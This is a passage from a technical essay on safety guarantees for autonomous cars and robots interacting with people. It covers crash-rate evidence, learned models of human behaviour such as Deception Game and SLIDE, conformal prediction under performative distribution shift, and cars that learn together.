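A count based on blame would leave out most of the crashes in the study, because the researchers judged that Waymo's car was not the primary contributor in 54 of the 64. That share is partly to be expected, since most crashes involve two vehicles and the other driver is often at fault, and the companies wrote the reports. The overall crash rate is more informative because it includes collisions that a car provokes without breaking a rule. For example, if Waymo's cars braked in ways that surprised people, more drivers should have run into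 them. The data suggest that fewer did, although the interval for being hit from behind just includes no difference.

### Why a record and a certificate are different

A crash record measures the safety of one driving policy among the road users it encountered. Waymo's cars began to drive more assertively in 2025, after the period the study covers, so the 68% figure describes cars that drove less assertively. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about simulators: one that predicts a policy's crash rate almost perfectly may fail for the next policy, if that policy confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled. This problem, called policy-induced distribution shift, also applies to data from real roads.

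Fatal crashes are also too rare for Waymo's record to show whether its cars cause fewer of them. Human drivers in the study's cities were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so over Waymo's 50 million miles they would have had about 1.1. Waymo had none, but a car with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers. They estimate that showing this would take 30 billion miles, and the count would have to restart after every change to the planning software. At Waymo's 2024 rate of about 40 million driverless miles a year, driving that far would take 750 years. Their objection to testing safety by mileage is much weaker for ordinary crashes, where 64 events were enough to show a large difference.

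An RSS certificate has the opposite weakness. It covers situations that have never occurred and remains valid when people's habits change, as long as they stay within its assumptions, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often people violate those assumptions. A car could keep exactly 40.4 metres behind every vehicle, never be responsible for a crash, and still have a poor safety record in a city where people brake hard and cut in.

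A fleet's own data could supply part of the missing estimate. Developers could log every time a driver ahead brakes harder than b_f, or a pedestrian steps out when the rules assume they will wait, even if no one gets hurt. These events should be far more common than crashes, so they would reveal a change in people's behaviour sooner.

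## Can a robot safely rely on a learned model of people?

The guarantees so far use the same action bound for everybody, so any pursuer might run at full speed and any driver ahead might brake at b_f. But a robot can also watch the particular person it is dealing with. Someone who has been strolling towards a bench for five seconds could sprint at the robot but probably won't, and a robot that keeps clear of every possible sprint will often freeze. Several research groups have therefore used a model of human behaviour to select the plausible actions, then computed the safe set against only those actions.

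### What a smaller bound changes

The calculation is still the worst-case game from the Isaacs equation, except that the opponent chooses from a smaller set. Removing options from the opponent can never lower the value V, so every state that was safe under the full bound stays safe, and some others become safe.

In the pursuit on the open floor, the robot could move at 1 m/s and the pursuer at 1.5 m/s, which made every distance up to 2.5 metres unsafe over four seconds. Suppose a model of this person's walking gives a negligible probability to speeds above 1.2 m/s. The unsafe radius shrinks to

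0.5 + (1.2 − 1) × 4 = 1.3 metres

The robot may now come as close as 1.4 metres to the person. But if the person does run at 1.5 m/s, they will reach the robot in 1.8 seconds. Distances between 1.3 and 2.5 metres are therefore safe only if the model is right about this person.

Noticing the mistake quickly doesn't help here, because the robot is already running directly away, which is its best action under either bound. It needed to keep a larger distance earlier. A learned bound therefore has to widen before the robot enters states that are safe only under the narrow bound.

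### Measuring how predictable someone is

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed a way for a robot to measure, while it moves, how well its model fits the person nearby. They start from the *noisily rational* model of human choice, which comes from economics and cognitive science:

P(u | x) = exp(β · Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u'))

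Here u is the person's action in state x, and the sum runs over every action u' they could take. Q is the value of an action to the person. For someone walking to a known destination, Q is minus the distance they would walk if they took step u and then went straight there. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

Fisac and colleagues treat β, which other researchers call the person's rationality, as the robot's confidence in its model. They do so because someone who steps around a coffee spill that the robot can't see is behaving sensibly, even though the model fits their behavior poorly.

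Suppose a person has two moves, and the expected one is worth 1 more than the other. The expected move has a probability of 0.88 if β = 2 and 0.50 if β = 0. The robot starts with a probability of 0.90 that β = 2. Each time it sees a move, it multiplies the probability of each β by the probability of that move under that β, then rescales the two results so they add up to one.

| Moves seen | Probability that β = 2 | Forecast chance that the next move is unexpected |
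|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 16% |
| One unexpected | 0.68 | 24% |
| Two unexpected | 0.34 | 37% |

If the designer has the robot guard against every move with a forecast chance of at least 30%, the bound widens after the second unexpected move. With a threshold of 20%, it widens after the first. Under both rules, the first unexpected move falls outside the bound, so the robot must rely on whatever distance it already has to stay safe.

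Someone could also behave predictably first and exploit the robot afterwards. After ten expected moves, the probability that β = 2 is 0.9996, and it then takes six unexpected moves to lower it to about a third. If the robot registers one move every half second, that takes three seconds instead of one. Fisac and colleagues limit this effect by letting the belief drift back towards even odds between observations, so that old evidence counts for less. Suppose the robot assumes before each move a 5% chance that the person has switched from one β to the other. The probability then settles at about 0.89 however long the person behaves predictably, and two unexpected moves again lower it to about a third. The drawback is that the robot never becomes much more confident than it was at the start.

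Fisac and colleagues used this model in a planner rather than in a safety game. The planner forecasts where the person will be and rejects any path with more than a 1% chance of collision, after adding a worst-case margin for the robot's own tracking errors. The researchers recorded 16 people on a total of 48 walks and replayed the recordings around a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a known destination, updating the drone's confidence in the model made little difference. When they had to go around a spill that the model left out, the drone that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with fixed high or low confidence came closer and took longer.

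The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. To save time, the planner uses the highest collision risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole path. If a path had five independent moments with a 1% risk each, the true risk would be 4.9%, but the planner would still estimate 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate tends to be too low, and rely on constant replanning to compensate. They also assume that people don't react to the drone, which excludes the interactions that matter most in traffic.

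### Leaders and followers

When a car merges into a roundabout, whether it fits often depends on whether the driver already there slows down. Tian and colleagues model this with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower responds to it. A human driver may take either role, so the robot car has to infer the role from how the other car moves. The method has five steps:

1. Compute how likely each trajectory of the human driver would be as a leader and as a follower, using a noisily rational model with three levels of β.
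2. Compare these forecasts with what the driver has just done, and update the joint probability of the role and β.
3. Discard future trajectories whose probability is no higher than 0.001.
4. Take the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining trajectories as the action bound, and look up the unsafe set for that bound, computed in advance.
5. Take control from the planner if the other car reaches the edge of that unsafe set.

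If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, the probability shifts to the lowest β. Nearly every trajectory then stays within the bound, which grows back towards everything the other car can physically do.

Tian and colleagues ran 20 simulated roundabout merges for each type of driver to compare this with a filter that always uses the full bound. The override rate is how often the safety controller took over.

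| Simulated driver | Override rate, full bound | Override rate, learned bound | Gain in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Distracted, holds constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |

Neither filter had a collision, although 20 runs per driver are too few to rule out occasional ones. Without confidence updating, the robot kept relying on the leader-follower model and collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. The leader and follower roles also mattered. With confidence updating but a model in which people ignore the robot, the override rate against the cooperative driver was 24.7, about the same as with no model.

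In 200 recorded interactions between real drivers, drivers entered the learned unsafe set less often than the full one. They also entered the smallest unsafe set the method could have produced, which was computed with hindsight from what the other driver did. Drivers routinely accept positions from which someone could force a collision. That may be reasonable, since other drivers seldom want to collide, but those positions are still unsafe if one of them does.

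Tian's design returns to the full bound, but it is not guaranteed to do so in time. At 1.4 metres in the pursuit example, the robot is safe while the bound is narrow and unsafe as soon as it widens, even though nobody has moved. The distracted driver was a mild test because constant controls fit the model badly from the start, which gave the robot time to detect the mismatch. A driver who slows down like a follower and then accelerates into the gap would be a much harder test, and the simulations did not include one.

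### Planning for what the robot will learn

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the timing problem by making the robot's belief part of the state. The game also includes the rule that updates this belief, so the safety calculation covers how the bound will widen or narrow as the person moves. In the simpler designs, each calculation assumes that the robot will learn nothing more about the person.

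The main example is a car approaching someone who is crossing the road on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction only. The car guards against all the moves a type of person can make while the probability of that type is at least a threshold ε. It stops guarding against them when the probability falls below ε and starts again as soon as it recovers. In the game, the opponent can choose moves that shift the car's belief about the type now in order to cause a collision later.

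The pursuit example shows roughly how this changes the safe distance. Suppose the robot starts out sure that the person walks at no more than 1.2 m/s, and that the person needs at least one second of ambiguous movement before the robot counts 1.5 m/s as plausible. In the worst case the gap shrinks by 0.2 metres in the first second and by 0.5 metres in each of the next three:

0.5 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.2 metres

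The unsafe radius of 1.3 metres was therefore too small even for a person who never makes an implausible move. The full bound gave 2.5 metres, which was slightly larger than necessary.

The robot can also act in order to learn. In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like moves to keep the car uncertain. The car steered left, which drew the person into a move that only a pedestrian would make. The car could then turn right and pass in front, because a pedestrian couldn't get back across fast enough to reach it.

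The proof depends on what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, which is that before a person makes any move, the robot already gives a probability of at least ε to some type that could make it. As long as this condition is met, the guarantee holds however much the person deceives the robot. If ε is zero, the robot guards against every type and the method becomes the ordinary worst-case game. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the inference on a large dataset, which makes the guarantee depend on how people behaved when the data were collected.

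The first test used a version with five state variables, small enough to solve accurately on a grid. The Deception Game controller had no failures in 1,000 trials and took 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 seconds for a controller that always guarded against both types. In a second set of trials, the person could make moves that belonged to a type with a probability of only 5%, although the controller assumed the person would only make moves that belonged to types with a probability of at least 20%. The Deception Game controller then failed in 3.3% of trials, while the controller that always guarded against both types never failed.

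The full problem has 18 state variables, including nine possible destinations for the person. Hu and colleagues solved it approximately with ISAACS, the adversarial training method described earlier, so the solution no longer comes with a proof of safety. A failure is a collision or leaving the road. The last column also counts trials that ran out of time.

| What the controller guards against | Failed, person obeys the hypothesis | Failed, person may break it | Did not finish, person may break it |
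|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely type | 40.7% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All currently plausible types, ignoring future learning | 31.2% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| All types, always | 22.3% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Plausible types, including future learning (Deception Game) | 5.7% | 36.4% | 36.4% |

When the person could break the hypothesis, the Deception Game's failure rate rose more than sixfold. The fully cautious controller failed much less often, but mostly because it froze, with the car still waiting at the end of about three quarters of its trials. These figures describe particular trained networks and aren't true worst cases. The cautious controller did better against the less restricted person, which could not happen if both sides played perfectly. This may be because the adversary had trained against a different controller.

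Breaking the hypothesis doesn't always lead to a crash. In one simulation, the robot initially put the probability that the person would not cross at 0.92, and the person later made moves that the robot had ruled out. The robot updated its belief quickly enough for the car to pass safely. Given the 36.4% failure rate above, this single run shows only that recovery is possible. In less hostile tests, where a simulated person walked to a destination with some randomness, the Deception Game controller failed in 0.5% of trials and the fully cautious one in 5.2%. When the simulated person wasn't trying to trick the car, the learned bound was both faster and safer.

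Hu and colleagues also replaced the two types with a traffic-forecasting neural network trained on recordings from Waymo's cars. They found that small deviations by the other driver could shift the network's forecasts sharply and quickly. An adversary trained in the game used such deviations to steer the forecasts and intercept the robot. The Deception Game controller passed safely in the examples they show, but they trained and tested it at only one intersection.

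### Influencing people with a way out

A robot's own movements also affect what people do. If a robot arm reaches for one of two mugs, a person at the same table may decide to take a bottle. Pandya and colleagues account for this in a method called SLIDE, which forecasts the person's next movements separately for each plan the robot might follow. The forecasts set the action bound, and the game again includes the robot's belief. The robot can then choose a plan because people tend to make room for it, provided that it can still avoid a collision if they don't. This condition addresses Trautman's worry that robots that try to control people would be dangerous, at least for actions within the bound, but not his worry that they would be obnoxious.

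SLIDE narrowed the bound to about 40% of the simulated person's full range of joint torques, compared with about 62% for forecasts that ignored the robot's plan. Most of this difference came from times when the person was not switching to another object. Around a switch, the two bounds were nearly the same size, because even forecasts that use the robot's plan are uncertain about when someone will give way.

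In 1,000 simulated trials, SLIDE took 1.9 seconds on average to reach an object, compared with 2.5 seconds for the version that ignored influence and 2.6 seconds for the controller trained against the full bound. Their collision rates were 1.9%, 1.5% and 1.4% respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance.

Pandya and colleagues programmed the simulated person to switch to a different kind of object if the robot seemed to want the same kind. They then tested the robot with two simulated people who did not follow that rule. A stubborn person who never switched made almost no difference, with collisions in 1.8% of trials and an average time of 2.0 seconds. This result suggests that the robot would lose little if real people learned to stop giving way to it. Collisions doubled to 3.8% with a person who always reached for the object that the robot seemed to want. Even that person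 was not trying to cause collisions, so someone who was might cause considerably more.

SLIDE cannot return to the full bound. Its forecasts change as the person moves, but the robot keeps using the same controller even if none of them fits. Pandya and colleagues leave a switch to the fully cautious controller for future work. They also suggest calibrating the forecasts, possibly with conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches error bounds to them. A switch triggered by bad forecasts would face the timing problem of Tian's design, unless the robot also stayed in states from which the cautious controller could still succeed. Staying in those states would protect people better but give up much of the freedom that the narrow bound created.

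None of these tests covers learning between encounters. The people were simulations or recordings, so they couldn't learn in one encounter that a robot is less cautious around people who seem to yield, and use that in the next. The robot also starts each encounter with a prior belief about people in general. If the public's habits change, that prior may be wrong for everyone at once, and the robot has to correct it again in every encounter.

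### Keeping the full bound and learning anyway

A robot can use a learned model of people without making its safety guarantee depend on that model. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) uses the model only in the planner and keeps a safety filter that protects against any human behavior within the assumed bound. An ordinary planner proposes an efficient path without accounting for the filter, which may then have to brake or swerve to keep the car safe. The SHARP planner predicts where the filter would intervene and chooses a path that makes this less likely. For example, the car waits behind a driver who is drifting between lanes and overtakes once that driver has moved over.

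In tests on Waymo recordings of 50 drivers in each of two scenarios, the planner lowered the driving penalty by at least 16% on average compared with a planner that didn't anticipate the filter. Its model assumes that people ignore the robot, but it still did better than the comparison planner when the simulated driver reacted to the car. A wrong forecast makes the car slower or less comfortable, but the filter's proof doesn't use the forecast, so there is no bound to restore. But the planner can't enlarge the safe set. If the full bound leaves no safe way through a crowd, good forecasts only help the robot stop more smoothly.

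Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, tried the full bound on a real car. Two cars start side by side and have to swap lanes within a short distance, as at a motorway junction. A planner with a probabilistic model of the other driver updates the desired path about three times a second. A lower-level controller follows that path and chooses the steering and tyre forces 100 times a second. When V gets close to zero, this controller may use only actions that keep V from falling whatever the other car does:

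min over u_H of ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0

Here u_R is the robot car's action and u_H is the other car's. Several actions usually satisfy this condition, and the controller picks the one that stays closest to the planned path. The more common filter instead applies the strongest evasive action. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) reports an earlier version of the experiments, in which the robot car completed the lane swap even though the other car swerved directly into its path. With the more common filter, the robot car swerved more violently and left the road.

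The full bound was usable here partly because Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and friction in the safety calculation. Against a faster opponent, the guarantee would cover only a limited time, as in the pursuit example. The calculation also needed seven state variables even with only one other car. The 2018 paper acknowledges that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

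## What happens to statistical guarantees when people react?

Pandya and colleagues suggested calibrating a robot's forecasts of people with *conformal prediction*, which uses a forecaster's past errors to find a distance that its next error will not exceed, with a chosen probability. The method needs no model of how people walk, and it works even with a poor forecaster, although the distance is then large. But the guarantee holds only if the next person behaves like the people in the recordings, and changing the robot's policy may change how people behave.

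### A radius from past errors

Suppose a developer has recordings of 99 pedestrians that the forecaster did not train on. For each pedestrian, the developer finds the largest distance between the forecast and actual positions at any moment of the encounter. The developer takes the 90th smallest of these distances as the *radius*. The next pedestrian's distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 distances, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the radius. If the radius is 0.6 metres, the car plans a path that stays at least 0.6 metres plus a collision margin away from the forecast position. It then avoids every pedestrian who stays within 0.6 metres of their forecast position, and may also avoid some who stray farther.

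With N recordings and a permitted failure rate α, the radius is the kth smallest distance, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If k is larger than N, there are too few recordings to give a finite radius. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 recordings, and guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, as in the step-out example, needs at least 9,999.

The argument about ranks requires the old and new encounters to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how probable they are. Independent encounters with the same population and the same car are exchangeable, but encounters may not be if the car's driving changes between them.

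### The radius changes what people do

The developer wants to use the radius to plan, but a new radius changes the plan. People may respond to the new plan, and their response changes the radius the car needs.

An invented example shows the circle. A car that keeps a radius of 2 metres barely affects pedestrians, and 90% of them stay within 0.6 metres of the forecast. When the car passes closer, people step aside or hesitate, and the forecasts get worse. Suppose that the radius needed to cover 90% of people is

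T(r) = 1.1 − 0.25 × r

where r is the radius the car is using. At 2 metres, T is 0.6. If the developer switches to a radius of 0.6 metres, T rises to 0.95, so the radius is more than a third too small from the first day. Measuring again and again gives 0.95, 0.86 and then 0.88 metres, where the radius in use and the radius needed agree.

Repeated measurement doesn't always settle. If people respond more strongly, so that T(r) = 2.2 − 1.5 × r, the two values again agree at 0.88 metres. But a developer who starts at 1 metre will measure 0.7, 1.15, 0.48 and 1.49 metres in turn, each further from 0.88 than the last.

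This policy-induced distribution shift can occur even if every pedestrian is a reactive agent that follows a fixed rule. This is because the forecaster here does not use the car's movements as an input, and the radius is based on forecast errors from encounters with one style of driving.

Methods for other kinds of change don't solve this. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes that a car can track through something observable, such as traffic density. The method trains a model to generate synthetic encounters for the current density, computes a radius from them, and enlarges it to allow for the model's errors. But traffic density would not reveal that people had started responding to a new driving policy. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts its permitted failure rate as new errors come in. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd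 Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that it reaches its target failure rate only as an average over a very long run. A robot could therefore fail often in its first weeks and still meet the target eventually.

### Performative prediction

When a bank changes its lending rule, it changes who gets credit and therefore who defaults. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. Its central object is the *distribution map*, which assigns to each deployed model the distribution of data that people produce in response. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that people produce in response to it. In the invented example, the radius of 0.88 metres is performatively stable.

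The obvious way to look for a stable model is to deploy one, collect data, retrain and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε bounds how far the data shift per unit of change in the model, β bounds how quickly the slope of the training loss can change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) report in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, five rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 32, but if it is 0.9, a tenfold reduction can take 22 rounds. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's three conditions on curvature, smoothness and sensitivity fails.

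A stable model's failure rate still holds after deployment, but it could be high, and a different policy might have led people to behave more safely.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) applies this theory to conformal prediction. The paper assumes that if two predictors are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ in the probability of any event by at most L × d, where L is a constant. Suppose L is 0.5 and a developer gets within 0.04 of the stable predictor, then calibrates on fresh data. Coverage at the stable point falls by at most 0.5 × 0.04, or two percentage points, so a 90% guarantee becomes 88%.

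The guarantee requires more data when people react more strongly. The amount needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is four times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful predictions in every such environment.

The proof compares two environments that are hard to tell apart at first but lead to very different forecasts after retraining. Suppose the car forecasts the share of pedestrians who will step out in each of two towns. In one town the true share is always one percentage point above the forecast, up to 99%, and in the other it is one point below, down to 1%. At a forecast of 50%, the developer has to tell 51% from 49%, which takes about 10,000 encounters. Yet retraining drives the forecast to 99% in the first town and 1% in the second. Until the developer knows which town it is, the only safe prediction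 is "this person will either step out or wait", which is useless. For any fixed number of encounters, the gap between the towns can be small enough that the developer can't reliably tell them apart. A useful guarantee may still be possible in a particular town where people react strongly, if the developer knows more about it than just L.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) takes a different route to stability. It shows that many standard learning algorithms produce a sequence of models such that picking one of them at random gives an approximately stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises the result. The approach requires many deployments. For a car, each deployment would be another driving policy tried on the public, and stability of the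 mixture would not make each policy in it safe.

### Correcting the radius in advance

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim for a guarantee in every round, including those before the system settles. Before the car drives with the new plan, they enlarge the radius to cover how people might respond.

They need two bounds. The first, β_T, limits how many metres a person's path can move per unit of change in the car's controls, over an encounter of T time steps. The second, L_U, limits how much the planner changes those controls per metre of change in the radius. Their product, κ = β_T × L_U, therefore limits how many metres a person's path can move for each metre the developer changes the radius. In the first invented example, κ is 0.25.

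The new radius must cover the errors measured under the old policy plus any extra error that the change of policy could cause:

r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|

Here q is the measured radius. The smallest solution depends on whether the old radius was too large or too small:

- If q ≤ r_old, then r_new = (q + κ × r_old) / (1 + κ).
- If q > r_old, then r_new = (q − κ × r_old) / (1 − κ).

With κ = 0.25, an old radius of 2 metres and a measured one of 0.6 metres, the new radius is

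(0.6 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.25 = 0.88 metres

The radius shrinks by 1.12 metres, so people's paths can move by up to 0.28 metres, and 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88. The invented pedestrians respond exactly as strongly as κ allows, so this single step reaches the stable value. If people responded less, 0.88 metres would be larger than necessary, and the next rounds would reduce it.

Now suppose the developer measures 1 metre while using 0.88 metres. The second formula gives 1.04 metres. If κ were 0.9, it would give 2.08 metres, because the reaction to each added metre cancels most of it. The explicit update requires κ to be below 1, because otherwise the second formula has no valid answer.

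The proof that the radii converge requires a smaller κ than the safety guarantee does. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, apart from measurement error, each round multiplies the distance to the stable radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This factor is 0.67 at κ = 0.25 and reaches 1 at κ = 1/3, so their proof of convergence covers only values below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1, each new radius is still safe under the assumptions.

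The per-round guarantee also accounts for the chance that the recordings are unrepresentative. In the tests, it provides 90% coverage with 95% confidence, which requires a larger radius. With 1,000 recordings, the formula uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st, which the ordinary formula would use. At the step-out example's rate of 1 in 10,000, the same formula would need about 150 million recordings in every round. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a tighter formula that would need about 30,000. That is feasible for a large fleet that pools many encounters, but the method assumes that the car repeats the same planned manoeuvre.

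### What the two simulations tested

In the first test, a simulated car drives past a pedestrian for five seconds. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and also moves away from the car, at up to 1 m/s when the car is very close. By design, the forecaster does not model this reaction. Each round has 1,000 runs, and the target is 90% coverage.

With the correction, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the target. Without the correction, recalibrating every round let coverage fall to near zero in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the radius stabilised. Two methods that kept using the initial error measurements had radii of about 0.54 metres and also lost nearly all their coverage.

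"Coverage" here is the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the forecast's radius throughout. Coverage near zero doesn't mean that nearly every run ended in a collision. This pedestrian moved away from the car, so some departures from the forecast probably made contact less likely. A pedestrian who speeds up to cross first could depart from the forecast just as far, but in a more dangerous direction.

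The second test put one simulated quadcopter among five others, with 200 runs per round and κ set to 0.6. At that value the convergence factor is 3, so the proof would allow the distance to the stable radius to triple each round. The radius nevertheless fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and to about 1 metre after five. The proof suggests this happened because the distance could triple only if the radius had to grow. While the radius is shrinking, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 here and below 1 for every κ below 1.

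All the methods in this test, including those without the correction, avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had trained together to avoid collisions, so they hardly changed their behaviour when the first one changed its policy. The corrected method ended with a smaller radius than the fixed methods' 1.31 metres and made more progress towards its goal. So the test supports the claim that the method can safely become less cautious, but provides no evidence that the correction prevents crashes.

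### Guarantees that start at the fixed point

Binny and Dixit also alternate between measuring errors and changing the radius, but their guarantee applies to the stable distribution at the end. They prove that the process converges if a one-metre change in the radius, after people react to it, changes the next calibrated radius by less than one metre. Until then, each calibrated radius is based on errors measured under the previous policy. They blend each new radius with the old one to keep the changes gradual, but they do not bound what people might do between updates.

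Their method also starts with no allowance for forecast errors. The table shows a simulation in which three vehicles all adapt and the developer retrains the forecaster each round. The target was at most 10% of positions outside the predicted region.

| Round | Positions outside the region | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.25% | 5.83% |
| 2 | 26.8% | 0.33% |
| 3 | 12.25% | 0% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 0% |

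The method met its target by the fourth round, and collisions had stopped by the third. The early failures do no harm in a simulator, but on a street the first rounds would expose people to a car whose stated coverage was badly wrong. When Binny and Dixit ran a version without retraining past its stopping point, the regions started changing again, which they take as a sign that its fixed point is unstable. A developer who stops as soon as two rounds agree could miss this.

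Their results also show that ignoring reactions can make the region too large or too small. With two vehicles, a single calibration produced a region so large that only 0.3% of positions fell outside it, although 15% were allowed to, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles that all adapted, a single calibration left 40.4% of positions outside the region, although only 10% were allowed.

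Huang and colleagues avoid early failures on the street by running the loop in simulation first. Before moving, the robot simulates how a crowd would respond to its plan, computes a radius from that simulation, plans again and repeats. If this loop converges and the planner can find a path, the guarantee holds, but only for the simulated people. In the tests, the same collision-avoidance algorithm controlled both the people in the planner's simulator and the people the robot met. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why a single repetition was enough, and expect real crowds to need more. Trautman and Patel found that simulated people yield too easily, which is a reason to doubt that repetition alone would make the guarantee hold for real crowds.

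With ten people, the method covered 93% of forecasts, compared with 85% for a radius calibrated on crowds without a robot. Success rates were almost the same, at 98% and 99%. The formal guarantee for a whole crowd is much weaker than these results. Its formula starts at 100% and subtracts a 5% error rate for each person at each of five future moments. This leaves at least 75% for one person, but a value below zero, and so no guarantee, for ten. To guarantee 90% for all ten, the robot would have to allow an error rate of only 0.2% per person and moment, which would require a larger radius.

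### Reactions that jump

The bound β_T requires that small changes in the car's controls cause only small changes in a person's path. This can fail when people decide whether to cross, because a slight change in the car's speed may lead someone to step out who would otherwise have waited. If a difference of 0.01 m/s puts a person 3 metres from where they would have been, β_T must be at least 300 metres per m/s. An even smaller difference could have the same effect, so no finite bound is large enough.

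Even without jumps, the calculated bound grows very quickly with the length of the encounter. A small difference that grows by 5% per time step is 11 times as large after 50 steps and 131 times as large after 100. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the bound far too cautious, and suggest estimating it by trying a range of radii and measuring how much people's paths move. But a test at widely spaced radii can understate a jump between them, and the estimate describes only how people reacted during the test.

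In the invented example, underestimating how strongly people respond causes a temporary failure. Suppose they respond twice as strongly as the developer thinks, so that T(r) = 1.6 − 0.5 × r. The developer still measures 0.6 metres at first and changes the radius to 0.88 metres, but people now need 1.16 metres. The developer discovers the error at the next measurement, after a full round of encounters with too small a radius.

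Mahrous and Di Pietro's measure of change handles jumps better because it counts how many people change their behaviour and ignores how far they move. If a new policy causes 2% of pedestrians to step out who would otherwise have waited, coverage falls by at most two points, and the developer can compensate by calibrating for 92%. But if the share stepping out rises from 5% to 50%, as in the step-out example, the bound guarantees only 45% coverage.

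### A safe place to start

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the developer knows a radius that is safe in the first round, and argue that a large enough radius will usually work. This is reasonable in an empty square, but in the 3-metre corridor from the freezing problem, a 2-metre radius around a pedestrian in the middle blocks the full width. The guarantee applies only if the planner can find a path, and a robot that never moves collects no data about how people respond to a moving one.

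Binny and Dixit's method can start anywhere, but then it has no guarantee until it converges. A developer could combine the two by starting on a wide, quiet street and transferring the result to a crowded one. That would bring back the original problem, because people on the two streets may react differently.

### People who remember

All these methods treat people's behaviour as a response to the car's current policy. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, argue that behaviour can also depend heavily on which models an institution deployed before, and that different groups learn about a new model at different speeds. Pedestrians used to a timid car may react differently to its new policy than pedestrians used to an aggressive one. The radius needed then depends on earlier policies as well as the current radius.

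Even a correct update rule can give the wrong radius if the developer measures before people have finished adjusting. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who takes months to build up a credit history after a lender changes its rules. Suppose that pedestrians make a tenth of their remaining adjustment each week. The developer has just cut the car's radius from 2 metres to 0.88, which is also the radius people will eventually need. After one week, though, the developer measures a need of only 0.63 metres. With κ = 0.25, the formula then allows a radius of 0.68 metres, but if the car uses that radius, people will eventually need 0.93. Within two weeks, fewer than 90% of them stay within 0.68 metres, even though κ was right and the developer followed the rule exactly.

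The developer could wait after each change until the measured errors stop moving. If people make a tenth of their remaining adjustment each week, they would complete 90% of it in about 22 weeks, so five updates would take over two years. Waiting also works only if people eventually settle, and those who keep learning from the car may not.

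## Can agents that learn together keep each other safe?

People who keep learning from a car may never settle into stable behavior, and the car's developer can't make them. A company that trains a whole fleet of robots has more control, because it can decide when each robot updates its policy, what each one is rewarded for and which rules they all follow. Kushwaha and colleagues call safe learning for several agents a young field with many open problems, but it already has proofs that wouldn't be possible if the other learners were members of the public.

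### Two cars that update at once

Suppose two automated cars from one company keep meeting at a crossing without traffic lights. Each can go or yield. Both earn 1 if exactly one goes and nothing if both yield, and they crash if both go.

At first both cars yield. Each then trains against the other's previous policy. The best response to a car that yields is to go, so both switch to going and collide. In the next round each trains against a car that goes, so both yield again. Each update to "go" is safe against the partner's old policy but unsafe against its new one. The cars share a reward, so selfishness doesn't cause the collision.

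Smaller changes can fail in the same way. Suppose each car goes in 5% of meetings, so they collide in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. The company allows collisions in 1%. If the other car stays at 5%, a car can go in 20% of meetings and just meet the limit. If both cars make this change, they collide in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of meetings.

The company could make the cars take turns. After the first car moves to 20%, the second detects that it has to stay at 5%. Or the company could limit the size of each step. If both cars move only to 10%, they collide in exactly 1% of meetings.

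### Taking turns in small steps

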